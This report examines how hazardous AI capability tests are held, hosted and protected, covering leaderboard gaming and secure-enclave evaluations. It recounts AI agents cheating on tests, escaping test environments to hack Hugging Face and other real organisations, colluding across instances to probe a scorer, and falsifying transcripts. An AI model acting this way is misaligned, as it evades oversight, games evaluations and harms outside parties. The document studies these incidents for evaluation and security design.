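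AISI's results on hacking have been more specific. In July 2026 it reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Other researchers can download these two models and run them on different tests.

The same month, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets around a task's rules may receive credit for a skill it does not have. AISI can find such cases because it has the records of the runs, but outsiders who see only a score must trust that AISI has checked for cheating.

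Governments also buy tests from private owners. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in addition to its work for the European Commission's AI Office. Some government results and the scores on SecureBio's dashboard may therefore come from the same organisation's tests. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence than agreement between separately written tests.

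### Relying on the developer's own report

Developers run many hazardous tests themselves, including some written by outsiders. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading companies, so when a company reports a score on a SecureBio test, either SecureBio or the company may have run it. Who ran the test matters because a developer chooses its own settings and decides which results to publish, while SecureBio earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

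In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed for Epoch AI the latest model reports from eight companies (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The rest used other methods, such as trials with human participants and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model. The percentages are based on few evaluations, with ten in Anthropic's report and four in OpenAI's.

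The question sets were the easiest part to judge because the most common ones, including VCT, had public descriptions and example questions. But OpenAI used an unpublished set on practical laboratory knowledge. For most of the other evaluations, Ho and Berg found so little detail that they could do little more than trust the results the companies reported.

One example comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people planned how to acquire biological weapons using either the model or only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no result could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not published the scoring guide or the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold was a mistake.

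Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, but they doubt that it explains all the omissions. Publishing the maximum score would not help anyone make a weapon. They also found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had carried out any biological risk evaluations.

Companies also rarely tested their models on each other's private evaluations. SecureBio's dashboard has since made it easier to compare models on the tests it covers, but it does not include the companies' own trials, which remain difficult to compare.

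The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which inexperienced participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either an early version of Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large effect on it. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model gave novices material help, which is a stronger claim than such a small trial can support. There may simply have been too few participants to detect an effect.

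### The four routes compared

| Route | Examples | Who may read the items | Who runs the model | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared on request | VCT, BioTIER, AILuminate's practice prompts | Approved developers, regulators and researchers, depending on the test | The recipient | Whatever the recipient publishes, except that MLCommons forbids publishing practice results |
| Run by the owner | SecureBio's non-public tests, AILuminate's official test | The owner, and developers that hold a licence | The owner | Scores or grades for named models |
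| Run by a government | AISI's science questions and cyber tests | The institute | The institute | General trends and some comparisons of named models |
| Run by the developer | Trials with human participants, tests licensed from others | The developer, and the owner of any licensed test | The developer | A summary in the model's report |

When an owner or a government hosts the test and queries a developer's model, the questions are also exposed to the developer's servers. The table leaves out the people who write and review the items. AILuminate, for instance, bought its prompts from three main suppliers, so people outside the host can read even a test that no submitter may read.

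### What an open portal would add

Approved researchers can already get a copy of VCT, and large AI companies can buy a licence or arrange an assessment. Query-only access would most help outsiders whom an owner would not trust with the items, such as small developers without a biosecurity team, because they have the fewest options now.

NIST already has some of the necessary infrastructure. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers voluntary testing of AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, with the same data and scoring for every participant. The first three subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, none of which requires NIST to return a score on a weapons-related capability.

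Owners may have good reason to keep such a portal closed, because someone trying to make a model more useful for attacks could submit each new version and keep the changes that raised its score. SecureBio's dashboard already shows which well-known models are most capable, but it does not test a stranger's modified model on demand. A host that accepted hazardous submissions would therefore have to check who was submitting, even though submitters would never see the test questions.

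## Who runs the host, and what has gone wrong

Five kinds of organisation host withheld tests: the non-profit that wrote the test, the developer of the model, a commercial evaluator, an industry consortium and a government institute. They differ in what they can legally hold, how well they can protect it, who pays them, and what happens when a score is wrong.

Governments have the clearest legal authority over hazardous items, because they can classify an item and prosecute people who leak it. A private host can hold classified items only if a government has cleared its staff and premises. For unclassified items, it relies mainly on contracts. Export rules can also limit a private host, for example when an American host works with foreign experts.

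| Host | Legal authority | Security | Independence | Funding | Accountability for a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit author | Contracts, within export rules | Often a small team | No model to sell, but may need developers' money | Grants, licences and commissions | Its reputation |
| Developer | Owns or licenses the items, within export rules | Large security staff, but the items sit close to the models | None | Its own budget | Regulators and public criticism |
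| Commercial evaluator | Contracts, within export rules | Specialist staff, but one error can affect many clients | Developers are its customers | Fees and investors | Clients, under private contracts |
| Industry consortium | Contracts, within export rules | Depends on its staff and suppliers | Members may include companies it tests | Members and grants | Members and published rules |
| Government institute | Can classify items and clear staff | Can draw on state security services | Needs no fees from developers, but is subject to politics | Public budget | The legislature, as far as secrecy allows |

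### Non-profit authors and the FrontierMath dispute

The people who wrote a test usually understand it best. They can tell whether a wrong answer comes from a faulty item or a weak model, and notice when refusals distort a score. A non-profit also has no model to sell and doesn't need a minister's approval to publish an embarrassing result. Some non-profits refuse developers' money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment for independent assessments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

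A non-profit with little other income may not be able to refuse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they test, as SecureBio does with its licences. An organisation that hosts a test it wrote is also judging its own work, and may be slow to admit that an item is faulty. A small organisation would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service that wanted its answer key.

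The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a funder can weaken trust in a non-profit's scores without anyone falsifying them. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write the test's mathematics problems, and Epoch AI needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the test in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model that December, when OpenAI reported a record score on the test. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as its partner, but did not yet explain that the company owned the problems and could see the solutions.

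Many of the mathematicians who had written problems knew none of this. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* claimed that most of them had expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI replied in 2025 that its agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It also said it should have been more open with them.

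The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied having used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either claim. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by scoring several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a holdout set it was still developing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The holdout was to have 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, though it could still pay mathematicians to solve them.

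Another term of the agreement would matter more for a hazardous test. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. If a biology test had the same clause, one of the tested companies could decide which outside experts could check the test for faults.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

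A host can also mislead the public by publishing only some of its scores, even if they are accurate. Critics made this complaint about Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began as an academic project. It has no answer key. Instead, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

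*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased model variants from Meta, which was preparing to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google in Arena contests from January to March 2025. Developers did not have to publish these variants' scores and could test many before releasing the best.

This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests *N* variants. Each measured score *β̂ₖ* is the variant's true skill plus some random error, because only a limited number of users vote. If the developer publishes the highest of the *N* scores, then on average

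E[max(*β̂₁*, …, *β̂ₙ*)] > E[*β̂ₖ*]

whenever there are at least two variants and some randomness. The developer tends to pick a variant that was lucky as well as good.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the leaderboard itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance can explain the gap, but a developer who could choose between the two scores would publish 1069. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

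Singh and colleagues and LMArena's operators disagree about how much developers gained in practice. Singh and colleagues found large gains in simulations, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. They put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new users voted. A hazardous test with a fixed set of items has no steady supply of new questions, so a lucky or overfitted score could last until the host brought in reserve items.

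LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, a company that employs many of the paper's authors and competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that conflict of interest. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena had missed the main point, that developers could still hide their weaker scores.

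The private tests also gave developers data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard.

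Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer. LMArena promised neither, but said that if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena (2025) has since added a public log of changes to its methods.

A developer might want a low score on a hazardous test because that makes its model look safe. It could submit several variants and publish the one that happened to get the most questions wrong. A host can prevent this by recording every submission and requiring the developer to say which version it will release.

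### Developers as hosts, and the Hugging Face breach

A developer that runs a hazardous test itself can keep its weights in-house and switch off the model's safeguards. But outsiders have little reason to trust the result, and different companies' scores may not be comparable. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported results on a subset of 477 tasks, while Google seems to have used the full set. OpenAI averaged four attempts for o3-mini, and Google averaged ten for Gemini 3.

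In July 2026, AI agents in a test that OpenAI was hosting itself escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

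OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI, the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

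Because of this motive, a host needs to protect its grading software as well as its answer key. It can also reduce the temptation by removing tasks that appear impossible. In OpenAI's incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among the 198 unsolved ones.

During the attack, agents also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the private data had been a hazardous test set, they would have published its items. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. A host may need transcripts to settle a dispute about a score, so it should keep them where the model cannot change them.

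OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

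OpenAI set or agreed to limits on the outside investigation. The three investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

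### Commercial evaluators and the misconfigured tests

Hiring a commercial evaluator gives a developer specialist skills and a result that its own staff did not produce. Only a few organisations can run the most advanced security tests. One is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage. Irregular's customers are the developers it tests, but it also has investor funding. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that it raised $80 million in 2025.

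After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet through Irregular's test environment and gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

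The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed until late July. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the test logs more closely.

Irregular's environment had also been open during tests for other developers. The company said that incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from one issue, which it had reported to them in late July. Anthropic says instead that it alerted Irregular, on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers told the public separately, with Google the last to do so.

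Irregular published its own review on 14 August. The review left out how many times the company's tests had ended in an attack on a real system, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The Blaze, a conservative news site, also repeated a computer scientist's criticism that the review was heavy on "marketing spin". EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the company had corrected the error the day it found out. Irregular has also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

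Developers have few alternatives if such a contractor makes a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

Anthropic's account describes attacks on outsiders, not stolen test items, but a model could have sent items out through the same connection. A host can more easily secure a question-and-answer test, such as SecureBio's virology test, because the model needs neither internet access nor the ability to run programs. Tests of agents are riskier because agents need software tools to do the tasks.

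### Industry consortia

A consortium such as MLCommons can spread the cost of a test over many members and fix the grading rules before anyone submits a model. Companies may accept its grades more readily than those of a rival or a regulator. But members may help run tests of their own products.

MLCommons took part in a recent pilot that ran some of its private AILuminate prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model. The pilot ran on Google's cloud, and half of the 30 authors listed on the paper by Trask and colleagues give Google as an affiliation. These ties to Google do little harm to the findings, because the pilot tested a way to keep secrets rather than the model's safety. A safety grade from the same group would need more independent checking.

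### Government institutes

A government host can hold classified items and use weapons specialists whose knowledge a private author may not be able to use lawfully. A private organisation could hardly host an item that would help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, without the state's involvement. A government host also does not need developers' fees, so it can publish a bad result without losing a customer. NIST's long record in face recognition suggests that competing companies will accept a government agency as a neutral host.

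But governments also buy AI and promote their own industries. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic over the company's concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Such a government might find it hard to treat the two companies' scores alike, or to convince others that it had. Foreign developers may also be unwilling to let it test their models.

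A host can also lose political support. Mother Jones reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, and that it also eliminated a third of the workforce at the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. Neither body hosted AI tests, but an AI institute that depends on the same kind of budget could lose its staff just as quickly, and its test sets would still need protection.

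Government hosts can have security failures too. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July 2026. From 25 to 28 July, agents in a test at the UK's AISI acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to a technical report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

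AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to the passage quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). EDRM notes that the attempts failed, AISI found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its closed environment. AISI's containment was no better than a careful private host's should be, but AISI published exact numbers, which Irregular had not done.

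The legal argument for government hosting is therefore stronger than the security argument. A government is the natural host for items that contain classified knowledge. For other items, a non-profit that does not depend on developers' money may be more credible, especially to foreign companies, if it can afford good security.

### What law and voluntary commitments require

The European Union's AI Act places its main testing duty on developers. Dave and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, must evaluate them under standardised protocols. The Act also allows, but does not require, the European Commission to test such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It does not require the Commission to run a permanent host.

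A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further and commits developers that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. A signatory can choose its evaluator, so the code gives no particular outsider a right to test a model.

According to Dave and colleagues, US federal policy required developers to report to the government on their models until 2025. After the incidents of summer 2026, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. StartupCafe reports that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop, restrict or suspend their models. That ability might limit the damage when a test goes wrong, but the bill would not regulate who holds the test items.

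Outside evaluators have also proposed rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, which published minimum conditions for independent evaluation in 2025. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Developers have committed to tying release decisions to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they set those thresholds themselves and can meet the commitment with in-house tests.

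None of these laws and commitments requires anyone to host a hazardous test set, or an existing host to admit third parties. If SecureBio, MLCommons or AISI declines to test a small developer's model, these laws and commitments give the developer no right to a score.

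## Designs and pilots that protect the items during a run

When a developer agrees to a hosted test but keeps its weights, the host has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where they arrive as readable text. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, while secure hardware and cryptography are meant to stop the developer from reading them. Researchers have tried these technical protections on a small scale, most recently with a commercial Google model.

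### Questions sent to a developer's model

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test material researchers gave OpenAI in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They examined 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, researchers used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Those 90 papers account for the 4.7 million samples from 263 tests mentioned earlier. The total is approximate because Balloccu and colleagues counted the whole dataset when a paper did not report how much it had used, and counted only the largest use when several papers used the same dataset. They could not tell whether OpenAI had trained on any of this material.

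The survey left out tests run through OpenAI's API because the company said it did not train on text sent that way. A host that uses an API is therefore better protected than these researchers were, but that protection depends on the developer keeping its promise. An employee or an intruder could still copy the questions.

A developer can hardly remove test questions once they are mixed in with other users' text. Researchers usually surround a question with instructions and sometimes reword it to see whether the model can still answer it, so a search for the original text would miss it. Balloccu and colleagues add that the instructions may make the leaked text more useful for training, even without the correct answers. Some researchers also sent the answers, either as worked examples or so that ChatGPT could grade other outputs against them. The host of a hazardous test would expose the answer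 key in the same way by using an outside company's model as a grader.

### What contracts and reserve items secure

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its recent pilot, that no-retention agreements and similar safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". But in the pilot's technical paper, Trask and colleagues, who include all three, warn that test questions could still enter later training by accident. An agreement may work well for years, but the host has no way to check whether it does.

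A contract also has exceptions, such as Anthropic's rule that reviewers may read text its safety systems have flagged. Nor does a contract protect against a thief who breaks in while the model is processing the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing proprietary models inadequately protect both sides, especially evaluators.

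A host can look for signs of a leak by comparing a model's scores on used and reserve items, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, but small tests can show only large differences. Suppose a model gets about 70% right on 100 used items and the host compares this with 100 reserve items. Chance alone will often produce a gap of up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. A leak that raised the score by five points would probably go unnoticed.

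Reserve items don't keep the questions secret during the run, because they also reach the developer once the host sends them through an API. An agreement and a reserve set may be enough when the questions are harmless and only the answers are dangerous. If the questions themselves are dangerous, the host needs a way to run the model on them without showing them to the developer.

### How an enclave works, step by step

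A secure enclave lets two parties combine their secrets on a computer whose owner cannot see them. Suppose an institute has 200 hazardous biology questions, a developer has a model, and they rent a machine from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues describe how the institute and developer could test the model on the questions, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar procedure formally.

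First, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. If the cloud company examined the memory or the disk, it would find only scrambled data.

Encryption alone does not protect the questions, because a program inside the enclave could send them out. The institute therefore needs to know which software is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the testing program, the layer below computes a hash of it, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. This step is called measurement.

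The chip then puts the fingerprints into an attestation report and signs it with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The report also includes a fresh random number from the institute and another from the developer, so nobody can fool them with an old report.

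Both parties compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get an identical copy with the same fingerprint. Without such a reproducible build, the report shows that the enclave is running some fixed software, but an outsider cannot tell what it does.

Only when the fingerprints match do the parties send their secrets. The enclave has created a public key *pk* and a secret key *sk*, and *pk* is part of the signed report. The institute uses *pk* to make a fresh key *k* and a locked copy of it, *c*:

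(*k*, *c*) ← Encapsulate(*pk*)

It encrypts the questions with *k* and sends them to the enclave together with *c*. Only the enclave has *sk*, so only the enclave can unlock the copy and decrypt the questions:

*k* ← Decapsulate(*sk*, *c*)

The developer sends its model in the same way, using a different key.

Both sides also have to approve the code before it runs. If they can read all of it, they can check that no line sends out the questions or the weights. But developers often want to hide the code that runs their model, and an institute may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code. An automatic check would then confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, which cannot send data over a network.

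Finally, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to one or both parties as agreed, and shuts down. Whoever rented the machine can switch it off early but has no other special powers.

The parties still have to trust the manufacturer of the chip, because the chip's lowest layers of software are secret and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to work together to defeat the system. That assumes the hardware has no serious flaws, but researchers have repeatedly found some. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that exploit patterns in encrypted memory, send malicious interrupts to the processor, or make two memory addresses refer to the same location. Users can refuse to send data to a machine with a known flaw, but that does not undo earlier leaks.

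### Five arrangements and what they cost

TRUCE, Microsoft Research's system for private testing, supports five ways to run a model on a test. Rajore and colleagues timed three of them with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, on machines with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Arrangement | What happens | Whom the parties have to trust | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | The host queries the developer's API | The developer, which receives the questions | Not timed |
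| Trusted dataset owner | The host runs an open-weight model itself | The host, to run the test correctly | Not timed |
| Trusted third party | A third party receives the model and the test | The third party, which can read both | 0.0530 |
| Enclave | The model and the test meet in encrypted memory | The chip's manufacturer and the software inside | 0.0535 |
| Multi-party cryptography | The two owners compute the result together on scrambled data | Each other, to follow the agreed steps | 12.3 |

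The enclave was only about 1% slower than an ordinary machine. For BERT, an older and much smaller language model, it was about 18% slower, but each sample still took less than two milliseconds. Rajore and colleagues got these figures from a small trial, averaging ten samples of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) for each language model. The figures are good evidence that the encryption itself adds little delay, but they do not show how an enclave would perform with a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering.

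Multi-party cryptography does not need special hardware. To see how it works, suppose Anna has the number 7 and Ben has 5, and they want to know only the sum. Anna splits her 7 into 20 and −13 and gives Ben the −13. Ben splits his 5 into 31 and −26 and gives Anna the 31. Anna's two parts add up to 51, and Ben's add up to −39. They announce these totals and add them to get 12. Ben can learn nothing about Anna's number from the −13, because she chose the split at random.

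A language model needs billions of such operations, many of them more complicated than addition, and the two computers have to keep exchanging data. For Llama 2, this made the run about 230 times slower than with a trusted third party. At the measured speed, the full test of 5,153 samples would take more than 17 hours instead of less than five minutes. The two computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with the 25.5 gigabytes the third party needed to receive.

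Seventeen hours may be acceptable for a test that a developer takes once before releasing a model, but today's most capable models are far larger than Llama 2 7B. The method also assumes that both parties know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which developers often keep secret. The most efficient versions also assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly. For a large proprietary model, an enclave is therefore more practical, even though its security depends on a manufacturer.

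### The 2024 pilot with stand-in secrets

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential questions.

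Each organisation kept its asset on its own servers and offered the other a made-up version with the same format. A researcher could write and try out the test code on these versions without seeing the originals. Staff at both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Once they approved it, the model and the questions travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who started the run received the result.

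With everyone on the same call and the servers and firewalls already set up, the teams took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and carry it out. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and reviews and approvals took most of the rest. Participants found the amount of technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection.

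The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together. It was a weak test of security, because nobody had a reason to steal GPT-2 or five public questions. The model's architecture was also visible, which a developer would not accept for a secret model. OpenMined expected larger models to bring a new risk, because they run on many processors at once and the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model.

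### Attestable Audits

Secrecy lets the developer cheat by placing a safer or weaker model in the enclave than the one it offers to customers, and the host could not tell. Attestable Audits, a design from the University of Cambridge, addresses this by linking a published score to one exact model.

The enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, signs them together with a single overall result, and publishes this record in a public log. When customers later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Customers can then confirm that an answer came from the model with the published score, but only if the developer also serves the model from an enclave. Outsiders could also use the log to see whether two models had faced the same hazardous test, because the data hashes would be identical, and the hashes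 would reveal nothing about the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and harmful conversations. The Amazon enclaves could not use GPUs and had little memory, so the model had to run on ordinary processors, compressed to four bits per weight.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
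|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the test about twice as expensive as running the compressed model on ordinary processors. The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for ordinary processors without an enclave. Based on the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, so a newer enclave that includes one should be much cheaper.

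The lower scores are a more serious problem for a dangerous-capability test. The uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher, though it was also set to handle longer texts, which may explain part of the gap. The enclave seems to have made little difference, since the compressed model scored about the same outside it. If a host has to compress a model to fit it into an enclave, its scores may make the full model look less dangerous than it is.

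Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers of a result can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but every enclave receives the secrets, and a flaw in any one could leak the whole test. The host of a hazardous test should therefore probably use only one manufacturer's enclave.

### Gemini on reserve prompts

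In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both the model and the test prompts needed protection. Trask and colleagues describe testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime.

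The test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor that encrypts memory. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

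The technical paper and the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined do not report a score, the number of prompts used or how long the runs took. The paper claims that an enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but the figure comes from NVIDIA. The pilot is therefore evidence that a developer and an evaluator can agree to such a test and complete it, but it provides no public evidence about how safe Gemini is. Outsiders also cannot check whether running the model in an enclave changed its results.

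Trask and colleagues also acknowledge several weaknesses in the protection:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and the automatic check could not cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes Google's private signing keys.
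- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses are more serious together than separately. An enclave should protect an evaluator's questions even from a developer that wants to read them. In this pilot, the developer also owned the cloud, supplied code that the evaluators could not read, and ran the service that verified the software. The 2024 pilot was better in one respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave and neither owned the model or the questions.

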